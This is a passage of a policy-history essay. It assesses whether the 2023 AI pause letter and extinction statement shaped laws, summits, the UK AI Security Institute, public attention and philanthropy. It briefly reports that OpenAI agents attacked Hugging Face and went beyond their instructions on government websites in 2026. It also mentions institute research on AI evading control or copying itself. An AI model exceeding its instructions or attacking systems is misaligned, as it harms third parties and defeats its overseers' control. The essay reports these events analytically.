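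For most of the policies in the pause letter, only the EU has binding rules, while the British and US governments rely mainly on AI companies' cooperation. A year after the letter, Aguirre complained that companies still faced "little-to-no legal liability" when people misused their systems. Liability remains one of the policies on which governments have done least, and in 2025 the European Commission abandoned its proposed AI Liability Directive, which the Future of Life Institute had supported.

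### What governments had already started

Similar policies on the list and in later laws are weak evidence of influence, because much of the list was already in progress. FLI documented this itself in its April 2023 paper:

- The EU's draft AI Act already required checks on high-risk systems before sale, some of them by independent bodies.
- The US standards agency NIST had published a voluntary framework for managing AI risks in January 2023.
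- The US had required licences for exports of many advanced chips since October 2022.
- Britain had an Office for Artificial Intelligence, the EU was planning an AI Board, and the US congressman Ted Lieu had announced a bill for an AI commission.

The less familiar ideas also predated the letter. FLI took its design for a national AI agency from a blueprint the economist Anton Korinek published in December 2021. Under that blueprint, the agency would decide which systems to oversee, such as those above a certain level of computing power. In August 2022, a British think tank and several Anthropic employees proposed that governments monitor large-scale computing.

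FLI wrote that its recommendations "largely reflect a broader consensus among AI policy experts". That makes the letter's influence much harder to detect, because a government that adopted one of these policies in 2024 could have got it from the letter, from experts who already agreed, or from its own unfinished plans.

### The EU's rules for general-purpose models

The EU AI Act sets two levels of duty for developers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. All developers must document how their models work, publish a summary of the training data and have a policy for complying with copyright law. Stricter rules cover models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. Its developer must notify the European Commission, test the model for dangers, reduce them, protect the model from theft and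 report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to fine developers a year later.

The European Commission's original proposal of April 2021 had no separate regime for AI models, since it regulated AI mainly by use, such as hiring or policing. In 2022 the member states began working on rules for general-purpose systems, and that December they put some into their version but left most of the detail for later. The regime for models, with its compute threshold, took shape during 2023, so this is the part the pause letter could have influenced.

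Work on EU rules for foundation models began before the pause letter. Euractiv, a news site on EU policy, reported on 14 March 2023 that the offices of Tudorache and Benifei had just circulated a first draft of duties for developers of such models. GPT-4 came out that same day and the pause letter two weeks later, so neither could have prompted the draft. ChatGPT is the obvious remaining prompt. The best evidence that the pause letter did affect regulation is a public letter of April 2023, in which the two men and ten colleagues mentioned it and promised rules for foundation models. The pause letter may have strengthened their position in the negotiations that followed, which lasted until December.

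### The 2023 executive order

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It used the Korean War-era Defense Production Act to require companies to tell the government when they trained a model using more than 10^26 calculations, ten times the EU's threshold, and to share the results of their safety tests. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report them. The order required the Commerce Department to propose rules making cloud companies report foreign customers who trained powerful models, and to write guidance on marking AI output.

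No other US measure has come as close to the letter's wording. The letter called for oversight and tracking of both "highly capable AI systems and large pools of computational capability", and the order required reports on each. That combination is more distinctive than a call for liability or a regulator. But the order cites no open letter, and people inside and outside government had proposed such tracking well before March 2023. The cloud rule extended an order that Donald Trump had signed in January 2021 to stop foreign hackers from renting American servers anonymously. In July 2023, seven leading companies had already promised the White House that outsiders would test their models before release.

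The thresholds also provide no evidence that officials borrowed the letter's dividing line. The letter drew its line at GPT-4, which Epoch AI estimates took about 2 × 10^25 calculations to train. The EU's threshold is about half that figure, and the American one was about five times as high. More important, companies that crossed either threshold had to report and test, but neither government told anyone to stop training.

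The order had been in force for less than fifteen months when Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. By then, California legislators had used its threshold of 10^26 operations in a bill.

### Britain's taskforce turns to safety

The UK government announced £100 million for its Foundation Model Taskforce on 24 April 2023. It planned to spend the money on infrastructure and on buying AI for public services, and expected the first pilots within six months. The announcement mentioned safety mainly as something people would need before they trusted the technology enough to use it. But eight weeks later, on 18 June, the government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce* described safety research in preparation for a global summit as the taskforce's key focus for the coming months.

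The extinction statement came out between the two announcements, and Sunak reportedly had it on his mind. On 24 May he met Altman, Hassabis and Amodei in Downing Street. According to TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), he surprised them by turning from economic opportunities to risks and asking why they had signed what he saw as a worrying declaration that AI was as risky as pandemics or nuclear war. At the same meeting, all three agreed to let the taskforce test their latest models before release. TIME attributes this account to two unnamed people with knowledge of the meeting.

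No other evidence links one of the statements so closely to a government decision, but CAIS published its statement on 30 May, six days after the meeting. Sunak may have known about it in advance, because the text was circulating among possible signatories and his guests may already have signed. Alternatively, TIME's sources, who described the meeting more than a year later, may have mixed it up with the following week's headlines. The first explanation is plausible enough that the statement narrowly passes the order test.

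Another, simpler explanation for the change of plan is that the three men persuaded Sunak themselves. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of British AI policy, records that they discussed the severity of existential risk with him that month and argued that Britain could lead an international summit. In The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), Sunak recalled them telling him that AI's abilities were accelerating and that the pace was "surprising even to them". That conversation could have gone much the same way if none of them had signed anything. At most, the signatures gave Sunak a reason to raise the subject and made it harder for his visitors to play it down.

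### What the taskforce became

In November 2023 the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, which tests models for dangers such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. TIME reports that officials had asked the companies that summer for their models' weights, which are the numbers that make up a trained network and the companies' most valuable asset. The companies refused. Officials found they could run their tests through an ordinary chat interface, dropped the request and privately admitted that they should never have made it. The companies did promise not to log the tests, so that nobody could adjust a model to pass them.

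In February 2025 the UK government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* (Meyer, 2025), in Fortune, described a significant change of approach. The institute's present programme suggests a narrower change. It still lists research on whether AI systems behave as their developers intend, how people could control systems that don't, and whether AI could copy itself or evade control. These topics are close to the concerns of the 2015 letter's attachment.

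The institute is large for a body of its kind. It reports a budget of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, plus policy and operations teams. It also distributes over £15 million in grants. The Star puts total government backing at £360 million, which must cover several years, and the workforce at roughly 100. That staff figure may be out of date or cover only researchers. The American counterpart, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, was due to receive about $10 million in 2026. At the exchange rate The Star used, the British budget is almost nine times that.

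In April 2026 the institute was the only government body outside the US to receive Anthropic's Mythos model for testing. Anthropic had withheld the model from the public because it feared what the model could do to computer networks. But companies take part voluntarily, the institute does not learn how they train their models, and it keeps much of its research private. It can report the flaws it finds, but only the company can decide whether to fix them or delay the release. This arrangement falls short of the capable regulator and compulsory audits on the pause letter's list.

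In October 2026 the government promised the institute another £120 million, which it said would protect against cyber, biological and other AI-enabled threats. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* linked the decision to that year's security incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic models.

### The Bletchley summit

Sunak announced the summit in June 2023 and held it at Bletchley Park at the start of November. A House of Lords committee had already raised the idea of an international meeting in 2018. A week after the summit, Matt Clifford, who had prepared it as the prime minister's representative, explained the reasons for it to MPs in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023).

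Clifford explained the decision by pointing to the cost and timing of new models. GPT-4 had reportedly cost about $60 million to train. Companies were expected to release models in 2024 that had cost 10 to 100 times as much, and nobody, including their makers, could say in advance what those models would be able to do. According to Clifford, Sunak's view in the summer was that the world was in "the calm before the storm". Asked what safety meant for the summit, Clifford began with who would have access to powerful systems and whether the systems would do what users intended. He mentioned neither of that year's statements in this answer. As a serving adviser defending his employer's event, he had reason to present the decision as a judgement about technology instead of a reaction to publicity. Still, the government would have had access to the forecast he relied on without a public statement.

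He listed four results. Twenty-eight countries, including the US and China, signed a declaration on the risks of the most advanced AI. They also agreed to commission a report on the state of the science, chaired by Bengio. Nine companies and a group of Western and allied governments agreed that the governments would test new models for the most extreme risks before release. Two more summits would follow.

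The testing agreement overlaps with the pause letter's call for independent outside experts to oversee safety, but it included no pause and no penalty for companies that backed out. Bengio's appointment is a more personal connection, since he had signed all three statements and advised on the pause letter. But Clifford called the appointment a coup because Bengio had won the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize.

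### From the Center for AI Safety to Sacramento

The clearest link between a statement's organisers and a law is in California. In 2024, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which KQED calls the centre's lobbying arm, was one of three official sponsors of Senate Bill 1047, introduced by Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco. In California, a sponsor is an outside group that helps a legislator develop a bill and campaigns for it. According to the California State Senate, the other sponsors were Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice, a youth organisation.

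SB 1047 applied to models that took more than 10^26 calculations and over $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut a model down, pay for a yearly outside audit and withhold any model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Late amendments softened the bill by replacing criminal penalties for lying to the government with civil ones and removing a proposed state regulator (Fortune, 2024). They left a smaller Board of Frontier Models in place, which is why a later Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysis could still describe the bill as creating a new agency.

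California's legislature passed the AI safety bill SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, after heavy industry lobbying. He still wrote that the state "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe", and he then asked a group of academics for advice on how to regulate advanced AI models.

In 2025 Wiener introduced SB 53, which left out much of SB 1047, and Newsom signed it that September. In December, Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on condition that lawmakers rewrite it along the lines of SB 53. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

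| | SB 1047 (2024, vetoed) | SB 53 (California, 2025) | RAISE Act (New York, 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reports of serious incidents | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | Within 72 hours |
| Compulsory outside audit | Yes | No | No |
| Ability to shut a model down | Yes | No | No |
| Ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models | Yes | No | No |
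| New oversight body | Yes | No | Yes |

The laws that passed mostly require disclosure. According to the California Legislature's summary, SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, release transparency reports and report critical incidents to the state's emergency services office. A company with a weak safety plan can comply fully if it publishes the plan and follows it. But these were the first American laws to impose safety duties specifically on developers of the most powerful models, and they passed in a form that large companies could accept.

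Little documentary evidence links these policies to the extinction statement. The legislative findings in SB 1047 and SB 53 mention neither 2023 statement. The California Senate Judiciary Committee explained SB 1047 as a way to avoid "the more catastrophic possibilities about which experts have raised alarms", which could refer to the extinction statement but could equally refer to many other warnings. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection argued instead that basic risk assessments were the least Californians should expect from an industry "claiming to have their best interests at heart". That argument doesn't depend on believing that AI could cause extinction.

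The later link, from SB 1047 to SB 53, is easier to document. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53* (2025) opens with SB 1047 and treats SB 53 as its successor, and SB 53's findings cite the academics Newsom consulted. Encode and Economic Security California Action were among the sponsors in 2025, but the Action Fund no longer was.

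In public, the Action Fund cited worried scientists without endorsing their gloomiest predictions. Nathan Calvin, its senior policy counsel, told KQED that "a lot of really eminent scientists" took the risks seriously, but that people could support SB 1047 without finding it plausible that an AI would wake up and kill everyone. Three signatories of the extinction statement, Hinton, Bengio and Russell, wrote a letter supporting the bill with the law professor Lawrence Lessig. They called the bill "remarkably light-touch" relative to the risks.

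The same organisation and some of the same people therefore backed both the statement and the bill, so the statement probably helped by giving an unfamiliar non-profit the credibility to be heard in a state capitol. But this overlap is not evidence that the bill needed the statement. CAIS already had its staff, money and scientists before May 2023, and the bill's central number, 10^26, came from Biden's executive order.

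### Washington in 2026

After revoking Biden's order, the Trump administration built its own system for checking models. In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it does not create a licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) concludes that this amounts to a licensing system in practice.

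For less than three weeks, the Commerce Department stopped Anthropic from offering two finished models. No one had taken powerful AI out of use in 2023. The pause letter had instead asked for a halt to training by every leading developer, under public rules. The administration has refused to release information about the testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

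The more likely influences are recent. In May 2026, a month after Anthropic announced Mythos and its hacking abilities, The Star reported that the administration was considering model-vetting rules somewhat similar to the British institute's approach. A framework that depends on access before release also resembles what Sunak obtained from three companies in 2023. If American officials did copy the British, any influence the extinction statement had on the taskforce would have reached Washington only indirectly, through British policy.

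Members of Congress have proposed going further. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three proposals they had put forward by 4 December, none of them law. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, in its revised form, sets no binding federal safety standards.
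- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company could release an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

The SAFE AI Act covers more of the pause letter's list than any earlier federal proposal. It provides for a regulator, outside evaluation and liability, and adds a brake on development. The brake has a precedent in OpenAI's suggestion, which the letter endorsed, that leading developers agree among themselves to limit the growth of their computing power. The bill's provision on unintended actions is closer to the events of summer 2026 than to the letter's list. That summer, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and went beyond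 their instructions on government websites, and no such incident was known when the letter was published in March 2023.

### Burnham's call for human control

The British case in late 2026 is easier to judge because the prime minister gave his reasons. On 30 November Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that countries must agree to keep people in control of AI. He promised to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact", with four parts:

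1. AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
2. Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
3. Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
4. AI works for the public good, and bad actors cannot misuse it.

The first of these is very close to the wording of the 2015 letter, and the third resembles the pause letter's request for outside oversight. These similarities are very weak evidence of influence, because people who work on AI safety have used such phrases for so long that an official could have picked them up almost anywhere.

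Burnham's own explanation, in the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), mentions none of the three statements. Drawing on conversations with the AI Security Institute and the heads of the laboratories, he said that AI was approaching a point where it could improve itself with little or no human involvement. He had spoken to Amodei and Hassabis two days earlier and planned to call Altman. He also cited a cyberattack on Britain's work and pensions ministry the week before, whose speed and nature suggested that the attackers had used AI. At his request, the institute published its briefing letter to him, which warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*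 (2026).

Burnham had by then consulted two of the three company leaders whom Sunak met in 2023, but he also had more than 100 technical specialists of his own to ask. New capabilities and a new attack explain why Burnham spoke when he did, but the government's expert body that could tell him what the capabilities meant exists because of decisions Sunak made in the spring and summer of 2023. The extinction statement may have influenced those decisions, if Sunak really did ask his visitors about it on 24 May.

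## Whether present harms lost attention and money

Some of the sharpest critics of the 2023 statements objected that warnings of extinction would draw attention and money away from people AI was already hurting.

Gebru, the linguist Emily Bender and two co-authors made this case two days after the release of the pause letter, which had cited their 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models. They agreed with some of the letter's requests, including watermarking, which they had proposed themselves, but wrote that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these requests, according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. In the DAIR Institute's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, they blamed "the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems" and asked regulators to focus on transparency, accountability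 and exploitative labour practices.

Others soon made the same complaint. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, quoted in the institute's *Elon Musk and several other technologists call for a pause*, said the letter "distracts from the regulation and enforcement we need in the here and now". In June 2023 Meredith Whittaker, the president of Signal, called existential risk a "ghost story" that was hijacking attention, and the researcher Deborah Raji said a "sci-fi narrative" was keeping people from problems they could start working on immediately. A *Nature* editorial that month, excerpted in the AI Now Institute's *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, said executives and technologists were dominating the debate while other communities were left out. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to fight bias in AI, said in October that playing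 down existing harms shifts "the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention".

Four researchers writing in the magazine *Noema* explained how warnings about extinction could draw attention away from present harms. People and institutions have limited attention and take cues from each other about where to direct it. A statement signed by famous scientists and company heads is a very strong cue. A minister who spends an afternoon on extinction cannot spend it on biased benefits software, and the people harmed by that software don't have equally prominent advocates.

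Whether a shift of attention towards extinction risk counts as a "distraction" depends partly on how seriously one takes that risk. But it is a factual question whether the public came to worry less about present harms, officials did less about them, or funders spent less on work to address them. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) found the distraction claim "largely unsupported", partly because attention to immediate concerns had not fallen and had sometimes grown. This is useful evidence, but it doesn't refute the claim, because attention to present harms might have grown more without the statements.

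### What headlines did to public concern

The best test of the claim about the public comes from three online experiments by Hoes and Gilardi with 10,800 participants. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. One group read five headlines with opening paragraphs about existential risks from AI, another read five about immediate risks, a third read five about benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the writing style the same across topics.

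Participants then rated three things:

- capability: how likely AI was to cause, or be capable of causing, a given problem
- likelihood: how probable the problem was within ten years
- impact: how significant it would be if it happened

Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses before collecting the data. Even if the headlines had no effect, three or four of these would pass the usual 5% test by chance, so they also adjusted the p-values for the number of tests. The table shows the effects of the existential headlines compared with no headlines.

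| Rating | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, existential risks | First | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Capability, immediate risks | First | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood, immediate risks | Second | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
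| | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact, immediate risks | Second | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people somewhat more worried about existential risk, and mostly did not make them less worried about immediate risks. If anything, concern about both tended to rise together. In the third experiment, participants considered immediate risks more likely than existential ones, whatever they had read.

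The drop of 0.42 in the second experiment is the only result that supports the distraction claim, and it narrowly misses the 5% significance threshold. The larger third experiment did not reproduce it. Its unadjusted p-value of 0.45 implies a margin of error of about 0.3 points either way, which is hard to reconcile with a true fall of 0.42. The effect could be confined to Britain, since half of the people in the second experiment were British, but there is no other sign of this. Hoes and Gilardi describe their findings on immediate harms as mixed, which is more cautious than their paper's title.

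These experiments are strong evidence against the idea that a frightening headline makes readers worry less about other problems. They are much less informative about the effect of months of coverage, because participants read only five items. By February 2024 the control group had also lived through a year of news about AI and extinction, which would shrink any difference between the groups.

A bigger problem is that a person can rate both bias and extinction nine out of ten, but a regulator has limited staff. If it has ten AI specialists and assigns four to catastrophic risk, six are left for everything else, even if all ten have become more worried about bias. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people perceive AI, accepts that the experiments are evidence against a simple effect on individuals but notes that they do not show what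 happens to institutional agendas, funding and expertise. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can create a "visibility gap" around documented harms.

### Searches and followers

In late 2023 an AI governance researcher looked for signs that concern about existential risk had drawn attention and money away from present harms, using real-world data on policies, internet searches, social media followers and grants. He disclosed that he was closer to the people worried about existential risk than to their critics.

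For searches, he used Google data from January 2022 onwards and a simple causal model. In linear form, it can be written as:

X = a·A + v

Y = b·X + c·A + u

- A is general interest in AI.
- X is interest in existential risk.
- Y is interest in a present harm, or in a person or organisation working on one.
- v and u are all the other, unobserved causes of X and Y.
- b is the effect of interest in existential risk on Y, which displacement would make negative.

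The model holds general interest in AI constant because it is a confounder, and assumes that the unobserved causes are independent of each other. The estimates of b cover 14 search topics and are in standard deviations. An increase of 0.3 would move a topic from an average week to one busier than about 62% of weeks.

| Search topic | Estimated effect (95% interval) | Change in searches after spring 2023 |
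|---|---|---|
| Emily Bender | +0.4 (0.20 to 0.59) | −0.1 |
| Algorithmic Justice League | +0.3 (0.06 to 0.49) | +0.3 |
| Algorithmic bias | +0.2 (−0.03 to 0.39) | +0.5 |
| AI ethics | −0.1 (−0.24 to −0.02) | +1.0 |
| Copyright | −0.3 (−0.44 to −0.10) | +1.3 |

The other nine estimates, like the one for algorithmic bias, were indistinguishable from zero. Of the remaining four, the two positive estimates are for a critic and a campaigning organisation, and the two negative ones are for subjects, AI ethics and copyright. This would make sense if journalists writing about extinction asked critics such as Bender for a reply but kept their articles focused on extinction. If so, attention to the critics is a poor measure of attention to the harms. Searches for both AI ethics and copyright still rose considerably after the spring, so at worst they rose less than they would have otherwise.

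The researcher himself called this weak evidence, mainly because the independence assumption is unlikely to hold. A Senate hearing that covers both extinction and algorithmic bias increases searches for both in the same week, which would appear in the model as existential risk drawing attention to bias. The error can also go the other way. If copyright lawsuits made news in the autumn, after the extinction headlines had faded, the estimate for copyright would be negative even if nobody had been distracted. As a check, he ran the model on well-known AI safety figures, expecting positive effects. He found +0.3 for Stuart Russell but only +0.1 for Yudkowsky, whose TIME article had helped cause the interest, and −0.1 for Paul Christiano.

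Critics of the statements also gained Twitter followers faster during and after the spring of 2023. Whittaker, Bender and Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist sceptical of claims about AI, had sudden jumps. The statements therefore did not silence them, but anyone with a view on AI was likely to gain followers that year.

### What officials put on the agenda

The best evidence that existential risk drew attention away from present harms is the programme of the Bletchley summit in November 2023. Three of its four round tables on risks dealt with subjects related to existential risk, while the fourth covered democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness and equality together. The British government had said beforehand that it did not mean to minimise misinformation, bias or job losses, but thought existing international processes and national policy were better suited to addressing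 them.

That division of labour is reasonable in principle, since one country's courts can deal with a biased hiring tool but not with a pandemic made with AI's help. It answers the critics only if the national work then happens. The summit was also a new event, so it did not replace an international meeting on bias. The British taskforce did not drop any work on bias when it turned to safety, which mainly displaced its plans to spread the use of AI.

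By contrast, Biden's executive order that same week addressed bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as reports on the most powerful models. Buolamwini, who had warned that month about where legislators were directing their attention, called it "quite comprehensive". Since June, members of Congress had also introduced bipartisan bills on workers' rights, deepfakes and interference in elections, although introducing a bill takes little effort. The White House's *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024) reported that, in the year after the order, AI developers voluntarily committed to curbing sexual abuse images made with AI.

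In March 2024 the American Civil Liberties Union, the AI Now Institute, Mozilla and others wrote to the government about its new AI Safety Institute, according to Data & Society's *Ensuring AI Safety Begins with Addressing Algorithmic Harms Now* (2024). They asked that emerging concerns not overshadow well-known harms. They also wanted the institute to "continue" taking a broad view of safety, so they were trying to keep present harms from being neglected more than reporting that they had been.

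The House of Lords warned that exaggerated fears for human existence must not distract policymakers from problems such as cyberattacks and child abuse images, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. Policymakers had moved away from existential risk by the Paris summit of February 2025. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) welcomed the shift because resources were limited. If the Bletchley summit did draw attention away from present harms, the effect on international summits lasted little more than a year.

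Narayanan once made the distraction argument but has since said he was wrong. He thinks neither individuals nor the coalitions that influence policy have been distracted. He sees the 2023 executive order as one of many cases in which people worried about catastrophe and people worried about present harms helped each other without meaning to.

### Laws since 2023

American states have passed far more laws about present harms than about catastrophe. MultiState's *How Deepfake Regulation Dominated State AI Policy in 2025* counted 144 new state AI laws that year, up from 99 in 2024, and 67 of the new laws restricted deepfakes. It singled out two laws on the most powerful models, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. By October 2026, Illinois had become the third state with such a law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

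Legislators have also been active on child safety. California enacted a law on companion chatbots two weeks after SB 53, according to Steptoe's *State AI Legislative Tracker*, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 100 bills specifically about chatbots introduced in 2026. Public alarm about a teenager's suicide is enough to explain much of this legislation, and three years of warnings about extinction evidently did not prevent it.

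However, the number of laws is a poor measure of how much each one does. Many deepfake laws are narrow. One in Texas requires websites and AI apps to remove sexual deepfakes within 72 hours of a reasonable request (MultiState, *2025 Enacted AI Laws*, 2025). Gebru and her co-authors had asked for the harder step of making companies answerable for how they build and use AI. Only 28 of the 144 laws put duties on private companies, and most of those applied to particular industries or uses.

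Progress on discrimination has been slower. Illinois has regulated AI in employment since January 2026, but Colorado's broader 2024 law against algorithmic discrimination takes effect only in January 2027, according to AI Law Tracker. California's legislature passed a bill in 2026 that would stop employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss workers. In mid-September, when the bill was awaiting the governor's decision, no other state had such a ban, according to *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026).

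States enacted AI laws slightly more slowly in 2026, with 109 by 1 July compared with 121 by the same date in 2025, according to Tech Policy Press' *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026). (Its 2025 total of 159 differs from MultiState's because the two count differently.) Concern about catastrophe is unlikely to have caused the drop. A more direct threat to state laws on both present harms and catastrophic risk is the task force that President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up at the end of 2025 to challenge them in court. IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* (2026) found that legislators were paying more attention that year to chatbots, health systems and algorithmic pricing, and also to the most powerful models.

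### Grants for work on present harms

In *Okezue Bell Statement*, published on US Senator Chuck Schumer's website, Bell argued that effective altruists' spending on long-term risks "diverts support away from groups addressing algorithmic injustice". The governance researcher's analysis of 2023 tested this claim using grants from the Ford and MacArthur foundations, two major funders of such groups, to the Algorithmic Justice League, Gebru's DAIR Institute and AI for the People.

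| Recipient | Funder | 2021 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic Justice League | Ford | $570,000 over five years | $1,330,000 over three years |
| Algorithmic Justice League | MacArthur | none listed | $500,000 over two years |
| DAIR Institute | Ford | $1,000,000 over three years | $1,100,000 over two years |
| DAIR Institute | MacArthur | $1,000,000 over two years | none listed |
| AI for the People | Ford | $300,000 | none listed |
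| AI for the People | MacArthur | $200,000 over two years | $350,000 over two years |

Ford nearly quadrupled its yearly support for the Algorithmic Justice League, from $114,000 to $443,000. But the six rows total $3.07 million in 2021 and $3.28 million in 2023, a rise of only 7%. The sample is small and early. Ford made its 2023 grants in August, less than three months after the extinction statement, and foundations often take longer than that to decide on a grant.

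Ten foundations pledged a much larger sum, the largest promised to address present harms. Kamala Harris, then the US vice president, announced the pledge on 1 November 2023 while visiting Britain for the AI summit, which critics accused of neglecting those harms. The foundations framed the pledge around Harris's priorities and did not mention either 2023 statement.

The pledged money may not all have been new. The Ford Foundation's *Philanthropies Launch New Initiative to Ensure AI Advances the Public Interest* described the ten foundations as "collectively contributing more than $200 million", while the Open Society Foundations' *Open Society and Other Funders Launch New Initiative* said they already "have $200 million invested in this field". Devex's *Major foundations form $200M funding coalition for ethical AI use* reported that they would invest at least that much and that some had started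 making grants. The foundations set no deadline and attached no amounts to particular projects, so their announcements provide no way to check whether they delivered the money.

A more specific pledge followed in October 2025, when ten foundations launched Humanity AI with $500 million over five years, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI*. Six of the ten, including Ford and MacArthur, had also joined the 2023 pledge, so adding the two sums could count some money twice. The programme also goes beyond present harms; its priorities include education and the arts.

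Humanity AI made the first grants from its shared fund in May 2026. The Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* lists $8 million for 12 organisations, including $500,000 each for the DAIR Institute and the AI Now Institute. The remaining $10 million was for an open call that did not close until 21 October, according to Humanity AI's *Open Call for Grants* (2026). The $18 million is less than 4% of the $500 million, but the foundations have spent more than that through separate grants, which also count towards the total.

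If the foundations keep to their schedule, Humanity AI will spend about $100 million a year. Coefficient Giving alone expects to commit more than $1 billion to AI safety, security and field-building in 2026. Work on present harms has therefore almost certainly become a smaller share of AI philanthropy, even though funding for it has grown. Anyone who thinks the two kinds of work should have similar resources has good reason to be unhappy with this.

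A smaller share of funding does not mean that money was diverted. Safety grants could have cost the DAIR Institute money only if the main safety donors, Moskovitz and Tuna, would otherwise have been likely to support it. Given their other giving, the money would more plausibly have gone to malaria charities than to campaigners against biased software.

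## Claims of company advantage and political backlash

The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the extinction statement, and some critics soon accused them of using the warnings to advertise their companies or to obtain rules that would favor them. Another complaint is that the warnings provoked a reaction from investors and politicians that set regulation back.

### Why the warnings might suit large companies

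PC Gamer's *AI industry begs someone to please stop the AI industry* suggested that the extinction statement could help established companies by making it harder for newcomers to compete. The law professor Ryan Calo proposed two other motives, hype and distraction from more immediate problems.

The investor Marc Andreessen made the best-known version of the argument. In June 2023 he published a 7,000-word essay defending AI, and in July he expanded on it in a podcast covered by Fortune (2023). He compared the campaign for AI regulation to Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol, which was supported by "Baptists" who sincerely believed that drink was ruining the country and "bootleggers" who expected to get rich by selling it illegally. In his analogy, the Baptists are people who fear catastrophe from AI, and the bootleggers are companies that would profit from rules that keep rivals out.

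Andreessen's argument doesn't require anyone to lie about the danger, because a sincere signatory can still be useful to a company that only wants protection. This makes it harder to answer than the version Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the Google Brain research team, put forward that October. Ng said some large technology companies were "creating fear of AI leading to human extinction" because they did not want to compete with open-source AI, which anyone can download and modify. Business Insider also quoted Ng calling the fear "a weapon for lobbyists". According to SiliconANGLE's *Google Brain founder Andrew Ng says threat of AI causing human extinction* (2023), Hinton replied that he had left Google to speak freely about the threat. His reply is a good answer to Ng, but it doesn't rebut Andreessen, whose argument allows for sincere signatories.

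In a post quoted by Futurism, LeCun accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of "attempting to perform a regulatory capture of the AI industry". The investor Bill Gurley had already told an audience in September that the leading companies were talking down open-source models because these were their biggest threat (Fortune, 2023).

Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist at the Hertie School in Berlin, has long objected to treating AI as an agent in its own right, because this helps the people who build and sell it avoid blame. The wording of the extinction statement is open to that objection, since it refers to a risk "from AI" and mentions no developer.

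Several of the accusers had commercial interests of their own. Andreessen's firm, Andreessen Horowitz, invests in AI start-ups, and LeCun worked for Meta, which competed with the three companies he named by giving its models away. In December 2023, Fortune (2023) described a contest between Meta and IBM on one side and Google and Microsoft on the other, with each side wanting a different kind of regulation. One argument for restricting open models, unrelated to profit, is that nobody can recall a model once its developer has released it.

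### What capture would look like

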